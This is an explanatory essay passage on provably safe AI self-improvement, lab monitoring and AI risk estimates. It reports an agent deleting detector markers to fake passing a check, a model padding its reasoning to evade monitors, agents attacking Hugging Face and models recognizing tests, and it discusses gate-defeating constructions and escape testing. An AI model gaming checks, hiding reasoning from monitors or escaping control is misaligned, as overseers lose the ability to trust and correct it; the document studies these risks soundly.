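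Suppose an AI system runs the gates of a dam. It may act only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms and rules $T$, that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that uses the same $T$ and obeys the same requirement. But building the successor is also an action, so the system must first prove that building it is safe.

It can't do so by going through the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will find proofs that the original is too slow to find. It has to argue in general terms. The successor will open a gate only if $T$ proves that opening it is safe, so opening it will be safe, *provided that whatever $T$ proves is true*. If $\Box X$ stands for "$T$ has a proof of $X$" and $\vdash$ for "proves", the system needs

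$$T \vdash \Box X \to X \quad \text{for every statement } X.$$

This looks harmless, since nobody would use $T$ without believing its proofs. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can establish "if I prove $X$, then $X$ is true" only when it can already prove $X$:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box X \to X, \text{ then } T \vdash X.$$

Suppose $T$ could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if $T$ proves it. Then by Löb's theorem, $T$ would prove that opening every gate at once is safe, whatever the state of the river. By the same argument, it would also prove that opening every gate at once is *unsafe*. $T$ would therefore be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove that any action is safe.

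The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three properties of $T$. If $T$ proves $X$, it also proves $\Box X$. $T$ proves that $\Box(X \to Y)$ and $\Box X$ together imply $\Box Y$. And $T$ proves $\Box X \to \Box\Box X$. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $X$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box X \to X$.

1. From the definition of $L$, $T$ proves $L \to (\Box L \to X)$.
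2. $T$ can prove that it has proved step 1, and its proofs combine, so it proves $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box X)$.
3. $T$ also proves $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, so with step 2 it proves $\Box L \to \Box X$.
4. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box X \to X$, so it proves $\Box L \to X$.
5. Step 4 is what $L$ states, so $T$ proves $L$.
6. $T$ can therefore prove $\Box L$, and with step 4 it proves $X$.

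The dam's system can still check any particular proof its successor shows it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that approving one judgement is much easier than approving in advance every judgement another agent might make. But a successor that had to wait for its slower predecessor to check each proof would hardly be an improvement. The obstacle also remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, for which Critch (2016) derived a version of the theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

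### Ways round the theorem

One solution is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. A system that uses $T_{100}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_{99}$. But each successor can prove less than the system that built it, and after 100 generations the chain reaches $T_0$ and has to stop.

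Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two endless chains in which the logic never falls below a chosen strength. They admitted that these methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and that their extension to uncertain environments was crude. Other logicians have changed the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two that don't.

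Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, set out the wider problem in "Vingean Reflection" (2015), named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincing characters much cleverer than himself. A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Someone who builds a smarter successor similarly needs to be confident about its goals without being able to predict its actions.

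They also discuss what goes wrong when an agent trusts its successors too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later version does, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. A good theory of self-improvement would have to let an agent trust a successor enough to build it, without allowing this endless delay.

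MIRI's best-known result on self-trust, "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, replaces proof with probability. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes. They work like prices in a betting market where no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm eventually learns to trust its later self. Roughly, if it assumes its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement at least about 90% today. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trust is approximate and falls short of proof.

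This is an advance, but it is far from a risk bound. The results hold in the limit, with no useful guarantee about any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The results also concern a later self that runs the same algorithm for longer, while a self-improving AI might switch to a new one. And the trust covers only beliefs about mathematics, so a successor could be right about every theorem and still pursue something its designers never intended.

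*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the emphasis on proof. It argues that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent's proofs about its surroundings are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on the probabilities it starts with. This objection is fair for claims about surroundings such as rivers and dams. It has less force for claims about code, such as that a successor still sends every command through a particular guard, because people can reason about code mathematically.

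### How the risk adds up

Without a proof, a developer might settle for a high probability that each generation stays aligned. If that probability is 0.99, given that all the earlier generations were aligned, then the chance that alignment survives 100 generations is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To keep the total risk over 100 generations to one in 100 million, the developer could allow each of them only

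$$\frac{10^{-8}}{100} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in 10 billion. Russell's limit is for a year, so the allowance depends on the pace of improvement. With three generations a year, each could carry a risk of about one in 300 million. With one a week, each would have to stay below about one in 5 billion.

The 0.37 assumes that every generation adds an independent 1% risk, but the true risk could be lower or higher. If the 1% is instead the chance that the company's alignment method doesn't work at all, and a method that works once works every time, then the total risk stays at 1% however many generations follow. Aligned systems might also get better at checking their successors. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed 2%. But more capable systems could be harder to check, and the risk per generation would then rise.

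If the risk per generation never falls below some fixed level, however small, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. But the total can stay finite if the allowance shrinks quickly enough. Suppose generation $k$ gets a share $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ of a total budget $\delta$. Since

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1},$$

nearly everything cancels when we add up the shares, and the first $n$ generations use

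$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right),$$

which is always less than $\delta$. With Russell's figure as the budget for the whole chain, the allowances are:

| Generation | Risk allowed | Share of budget used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 million | 50% |
| 10 | 1 in 11 billion | 91% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 trillion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 99.9% |

The hundredth generation has to be about 5,000 times safer than the first. An endless series of generations is mathematically possible only if developers' ability to assure safety also improves without limit.

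### Three machines that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed the strictest design in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its own hardware and software, whatever its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. It searches for a proof that a change to its code would increase its expected utility, and makes the change only if it finds such a proof. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber answers the worry that the machine might give itself an easier goal by pointing out that it could replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement was useful according to the present one.

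This would protect any goal very well, whether good or bad. The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, which in practice is nearly all of them. For example, a programmer may think that an AI system would write better code with an extra testing tool, but the result depends on details of the system's training that nobody can express as axioms. If the machine had to trust everything a new proof searcher would prove before replacing its own, it would also run into Löb's theorem.

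Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with test results in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with a simple agent, built around a language model, that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, had it rewrite part of its own code, and tested the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the score on one set of tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. The rewrites had added better editing tools and a way to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. Neither the language model nor the procedure for choosing agents from the archive changed.

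The best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage, so the experiment gives some idea of the progress a strict gate might prevent.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. A program detected false claims using markers in the agents' records. One agent removed the markers, which defeated the detector without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers found no sign of malice in the agents, and Goodhart's law can apply without it. They could trace what had happened because they had kept every version of the code.

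Later designs leave less time for checking. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A regulator who wanted to certify each version would have trouble telling when one ended and the next began.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that is weaker than proof but stronger than plain testing. The check freezes a proposed version, compares it with the current one on fresh data, and accepts it only if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough. The permitted chance of a mistake shrinks with each attempt, for instance to $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ on attempt $k$, so the chance of *ever* accepting a change that doesn't help stays below $\delta$.

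They tried the gate on a program that estimates areas under curves, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When changes only had to pass a brief test, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one that didn't help. With the gate, none did, but it needed about nine times as much testing. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate per attempt did just as well with slightly less testing. In a further trial, the gate accepted a change that raised an image classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points, then rejected another that had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on newly drawn data.

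A very small error budget requires surprisingly little extra testing. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, 59,000 paired tests are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by two percentage points, with a 2.5% limit on the chance of a mistake. The table's limit for generation 100 is one in a trillion, which is 25 billion times smaller, but it requires only about four times as many tests (230,000).

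But that error is a mistake about the average score. Suppose the new version does its tasks slightly better but has a one in 10 million chance per task of causing a catastrophe. The 230,000 tests would have only about a 2% chance of including such a case, and a single failure would barely change the average. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't bound catastrophic losses. The guarantee also requires the gate, the test data and the record of the budget to be out of the system's reach, so the system can't improve its own checks. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt is capped, the gate will accept only finitely many changes, so a company using such a gate would stay within its risk budget and eventually stop improving its system.

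### Do the impossibility theorems rule out a safe gate?

Some critics argue that no gate could work. They often start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies similar reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program would ever harm people. For any program, we could then write a new one that runs the original and, if it finishes, does something harmful. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the checker can't exist.

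The theorem is correct, but designers can answer it as they can answer Yao, by building only systems that come with a proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off precise for self-improvement by proving that no automatic gate can both block every change that isn't an improvement and pass every change that is. Either is easy alone. For example, a gate that rejects every change never makes a dangerous mistake.

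A regulator with a limit on risk needs only the first half. Missed improvements are a loss to the company and its customers, but they don't directly endanger anyone. The theorem therefore allows a safe gate but shows that it must sometimes reject good systems. It doesn't show how many, and for AGI it could be nearly all of them. Choosing provable systems may not be enough either, because an AI whose own code satisfies the proof might write and run another program that doesn't, unless the proof covers what it can run.

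In their proof, Moser and colleagues make a gate fail by constructing a new version that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the gate predicts. The new version performs badly if accepted and would have performed well if rejected. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists, and a system that sees enough acceptances and rejections may learn to predict the gate anyway.

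The trick fails if the gate tests a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, and evaluates only what they do in that time. A candidate then can't run the gate on itself, because the gate takes longer to run than the candidate is allowed. Companies test their systems in roughly this way. But the guarantee from such a gate covers only the test score, and Moser and colleagues show how the score can rise while the system gets worse.

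Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them on a timed test, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another that was too slow to count. After five updates, the test score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the system can do has fallen from ten to five. Every update met the gate's standard, and the loss involved no cheating and no program that referred to itself. A longer test would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how much damage could build up between long tests if the system adapted to the schedule.

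These theorems don't apply to a gate that relies on human judgment, so no mathematical proof has ruled out human oversight. People may still be unreliable judges of systems more capable than themselves.

### AI research by AI in 2026

No leading company runs a Gödel machine of any kind to produce its main models. People and AI models together write the code, run the experiments and train the next model, which the company then tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

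Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely without people. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that, for now, people decide what needs doing and agents take on limited pieces of the work.

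These are the companies' own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that almost everything outsiders know comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures. One partial exception is an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Globaia, a non-profit organisation, reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. If doubling the pace doubled the number of generations a year, Russell's yearly limit would allow each generation half the risk.

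Claude's judgement is improving more slowly than its coding. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen the wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a central question for alignment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

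Löb's theorem has little direct bearing here, because nobody requires Claude to prove that its successor is safe. But the practical problem behind the theorem already exists. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. People can't check each one, so automated monitors do. The monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to more than 21,000 that month. A separate system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, much of which Claude wrote. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. That is useful, but when Claude reviews code it wrote, it may well miss the same problems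 it missed while writing it.

Moser and colleagues' ten tasks match current practice more closely than anything in the work on proof. A company that approves each model on its test results could make the same mistake several times in a row if what it was losing showed up only after the tests ended. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". It also thinks the models might solve the problem, or be wise enough to stop, and gives no probability for either outcome.

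A regulator could avoid certifying every generation from scratch by certifying the parts that stay the same. The guard at the chemical plant worked for any AI behind it, and Wu and colleagues' gate likewise depends on a layer that no update can change. At an AI company, that layer would include the tests, monitors and shutdown controls. A rule could require people to write or fully understand every change to them, however much of the other code AI wrote. This would slow development, because Anthropic reports that human review of code is already a bottleneck.

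## The risk figures AI developers and assessors produce now

AI companies decide every few months whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell. They do this without a bound on the risk, and they seldom publish even an estimate of it. They mostly publish lists of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. Most risk estimates come from outside researchers and from individual experts speaking for themselves.

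### Dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

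Some of these thresholds contain numbers. For example, OpenAI classes a system as Critical for self-improvement if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. But that number measures speed, and nobody has worked out how it relates to the chance of losing control. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't say what probability would be sufficient.

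OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are measurable, plausible, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025 several abilities a model might have did not yet meet these criteria, including the ability to act alone for long periods, copy itself, undermine safeguards and deliberately do badly on tests. These abilities matter most for loss of control. It is reasonable not to set a threshold that nobody can test, but as a result OpenAI's firmest rules covered the dangers it understood best.

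In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt common thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), one of the measures would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th piece that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

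$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity during training with little computation, although they would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into pieces. Perplexity is a rough measure of ability, like the amount of computation used in training, and two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently.

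OpenAI would therefore combine it with a measure of monitorability, how reliably a monitor can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. This is closer to what a regulator would want to know. But testers can measure it only for misbehaviour they already know about, and some models are becoming harder to monitor. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill its written reasoning with irrelevant remarks about "a calm visual scene" and still answer a question correctly. An older OpenAI model given the same instruction eventually stopped following it and solved the problem in its written reasoning.

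### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also uses capability thresholds and commits the company to publishing risk reports. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". In 2025 it called a similar risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". The change in wording suggests that the risk has grown, but readers can't tell whether it has doubled or become 100 times greater.

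An Anthropic engineer might use "low" for a risk of one in 100, while a regulator reading the report might take it to mean one in a million. Both could accept every word of the report even though their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. A wide numerical range would avoid false precision just as a verbal rating does. If the company gave the risk as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 while this model is in service", it would be admitting a lot of uncertainty, but the regulator would still know that the company could not rule out one in 1,000.

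A company can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) without stating a probability of catastrophe. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The estimates may be quantitative or qualitative. Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, using measurable tiers that they must define by capability and may also define by estimated risk.

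The code also covers less of a company's internal use of its models than supporters of a halt would want. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the European rules and a similar Californian law. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight.

### Safety cases

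A safety case could connect all this evidence to a conclusion about risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers use one to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for a safety case. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For systems too advanced for people to assess, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had earned people's trust.

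The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. Developers then need evidence that they can control the model or trust it, which is harder to get because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested.

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It wrote that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It expected that a complete case could run to hundreds of pages. Two years later, OpenAI still called safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as saying that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability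 adds complexity.

OpenAI made that remark in its September 2026 guidelines on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI asks developers to check training tasks for ways to cheat, to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and to pause a run automatically if a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. It also asks them to track how often a model recognizes a test, and to stop if this happens too often. A company could follow all this advice without calculating any probability of harm.

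Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), calls the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count every attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good idea for anyone who wants a risk figure, because catastrophes are too rare to count, but attempts may be common enough to show whether the danger is growing, much as airlines learn from near misses.

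By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: training and tests in isolated environments, use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on cutting the model off from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If these teams failed 10,000 times in a row, the rule from software testing would put an upper bound of about three in 10,000 on the chance of escape per attempt, but only for models no better at escaping than the ones that tried.

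OpenAI then judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient". Such reviews can stop a product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest with users than its predecessor. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to detect whether it has got worse, but it doesn't show whether the predecessor was safe enough.

### Objections from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is by three researchers at the University of York, which has specialised in safety cases for decades. They note that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and that engineers begin one when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. An airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and its manufacturer couldn't show that it was safe just by reporting that the test aircraft hadn't crashed.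 *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI developers for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it.

The danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a company writing a document to confirm a decision it has already made. One published template for AI lists evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. It omits an explanation of why that evidence is enough, which a safety engineer would look for first.

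The York researchers also slip when they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, as an example of reducing risk. A new training method reduced the "risk of scheming" from over 10% to under 1%, and the York researchers suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those percentages measure how often models took hidden actions in artificial tests. If a model handled a million similar tasks a day, 1% would mean 10,000 hidden actions a day. Even if most were harmless, one might not be, so the percentage alone is little guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

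Their main criticism is still right, though OpenAI's reviews at several stages partly address it. But aircraft engineers can rely on design decisions because they can usually predict the effects. An AI developer who changes the training data often has to train the model to find out what the change does. The York researchers themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with general-purpose AI. Starting the safety case earlier wouldn't supply the missing probability, but it would probably make developers more careful, and it would leave a record that others could challenge.

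They also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the argument should fit the particular system. Their objection doesn't rule out a numerical limit. At Sizewell, engineers had to show that the computer would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, but could choose how to show it.

### From benchmark scores to damage

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is one input to a risk calculation, and that developers mostly measure capability without going on to calculate risk. The damage a model does through hacking, for example, depends on its skill, who uses it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. A full risk model sets out the steps from the source of danger to the harm, then estimates how likely and how damaging each step is.

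SaferAI, the French non-profit organisation where most of these researchers work, has built nine such models of cyberattacks by people using AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose criminal gangs try to lock small companies' computers and demand a ransom. To succeed, a gang has to break in, which works 25% of the time, then spread through the network (50%), and then lock the files before anyone notices (40%). The chance of success is

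$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 5\%.$$

Now suppose a new AI model writes such convincing emails that gangs break in 35% of the time, which raises an attack's overall chance of success to 7%. The model also attracts new gangs, speeds up their work and helps them choose richer victims.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
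| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Total damage per year | $10 million | $27.7 million |

The damage nearly triples, although no single input rises by more than half. The company could also use the table to choose safeguards. For instance, preventing the extra attempts would save more than preventing the extra damage per victim.

The left-hand column could come from police and insurance records. For the right-hand column, SaferAI asked experts how an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would change each input. The experts gave estimates, then revised them after seeing one another's answers. SaferAI also had language models act as experts. A computer then drew a value for each input from the range of answers, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a range for the total.

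How wide that range should be depends on whether the errors are independent. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about

$$2^{\sqrt{4}} = 4.$$

But if the experts overrate AI in general, all four inputs will be too high together. If each is twice as high as it should be, the total could be too high by a factor of $2^4 = 16$. The errors are linked, like failures in two hydraulic systems that share contaminated fluid. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

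SaferAI modelled misuse, so its scenarios start with a human attacker. No human attacker directed OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A model like the one in the table would have estimated the risk of that attack as zero, even with good data on criminal gangs.

"Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI", a 2025 paper by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a method meant to make such omissions less likely. Assessors work through a list of a system's features, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each feature might lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms. They assign each path a range of likelihood and severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

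The method resembles the one Rasmussen used in his study of reactors, but he had failure rates for many of the pumps and valves. For loss of control, the assessors would have to make up most of the inputs. Suppose a path has five steps, such as the model acquiring a harmful goal, hiding it and escaping its monitors. An assessor who gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets one in 100,000. Another who gives each step 30% gets about one in 400. Their results differ by a factor of 243, and neither could show that the other was wrong about any step.

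Even so, the second assessor has learned something by breaking the problem down, because the two assessors can now argue about monitors specifically rather than catastrophe in general. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with absolute requirements for unacceptable events. One such requirement is aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a disaster. Developers can't yet give absolute assurances about AI systems they don't understand, so the researchers call for urgent work on AI that people can verify.

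### A certificate for a braking system

A narrow AI system is easier to assess because its task and surroundings are limited. *Bounding the Black Box* applies its bell-curve method to a car's automatic brakes. Testers can use the method without seeing how the system works inside.

To test how well a network recognizes pedestrians, researchers pick pictures of pedestrians at random. For each picture the network classifies correctly, they use the bell curve to estimate how often a slight alteration would cause a mistake. They then average these estimates and calculate how far that average could be from the true one. On small networks, this method took under 16 minutes, while an exact calculation took hours. On slightly larger networks, the exact calculation didn't finish within a day.

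The certified figure excludes mistakes the network makes on unaltered pictures. Suppose the network recognizes the pedestrian in 980 of 1,000 unaltered pictures. The testers alter only those 980, and might find that one alteration in 10,000 causes a mistake. The certified figure would then be one in 10,000, even though the network missed 2% of the pedestrians in the unaltered pictures. A regulator would have to count those mistakes separately.

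An average failure rate can also hide a danger concentrated in rare cases. If the network misses one in 10,000 pedestrians, it could have a small chance of missing any pedestrian, or it could always miss a rare kind of pedestrian, such as someone in a wheelchair at night.

The calculation of the margin of error uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For results between 0 and 1, the number of pictures needed to bring the average within a margin $t$ of the true value, with 95% confidence, is

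$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

A margin of one percentage point requires about 18,400 pictures. A margin of one in 100 million, the size of Russell's limit, would require about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, or more than two million pictures for every person alive. The method suits a regulator who wants to know whether brakes work 99% or 99.9% of the time, but it can't measure probabilities as small as those in the debate over AGI, even for a machine that only brakes.

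### What experts believe

The only available probabilities of catastrophe from AGI are beliefs. The best-known recent one is Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He published it in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

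Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, so he knows the evidence well. But Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the 10% figure was his personal view, not the company's, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. His figure therefore mostly concerns systems that nobody has built. It is also a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. The figures Russell often quotes from company heads are no more precise.

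In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Many of the researchers probably had no settled probability in mind and reacted to the wording, though the two groups may simply have held different views.

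Forecasters with good records on other questions put the risk lower than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, these "superforecasters" gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave it 3%. The two groups had spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

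Tegmark has tried to calculate the probability instead of polling people about it. In "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), he and three co-authors had language models play games in which a weaker model tried to oversee a stronger one. They rated the models on a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side should score ten points for every one its opponent scores. They then calculated how well oversight would work if people used a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one. Against a system 400 points ahead, they found that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% in a simulated conflict.

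Tegmark concluded that the "Compton constant", the chance that a race to AGI ends in loss of control, is above 90%. The games are better evidence than a poll of opinion, because other researchers can repeat them and might get different results. But extrapolating from a game to control of the world rests entirely on judgement. The results for a 400-point gap range from 9% to 52% depending on the game, and nobody knows which game the future will resemble.

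### Are the numbers worth using?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think policymakers should ignore all such figures. In a 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", they examine three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, but no past extinction resembles one caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they consider little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

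A good forecasting record doesn't help much, because it says little about skill with rare events. Forecasters often receive a penalty equal to the square of the error in their probability. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 60% receives an average penalty of 0.01 for that mistake. Someone who says one in 100 when the true chance is one in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, but the penalty is only

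$$(0.01-0.001)^2 = 0.000081.$$

A forecaster could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still rank near the top.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures are weak evidence, and their objection seriously weakens the argument that AI must stop *because* the risk is 10% or 25%. It weakens Russell's argument less, because under his rule a risk that nobody can estimate reliably is a reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that burden of proof, but they need a separate argument against it.

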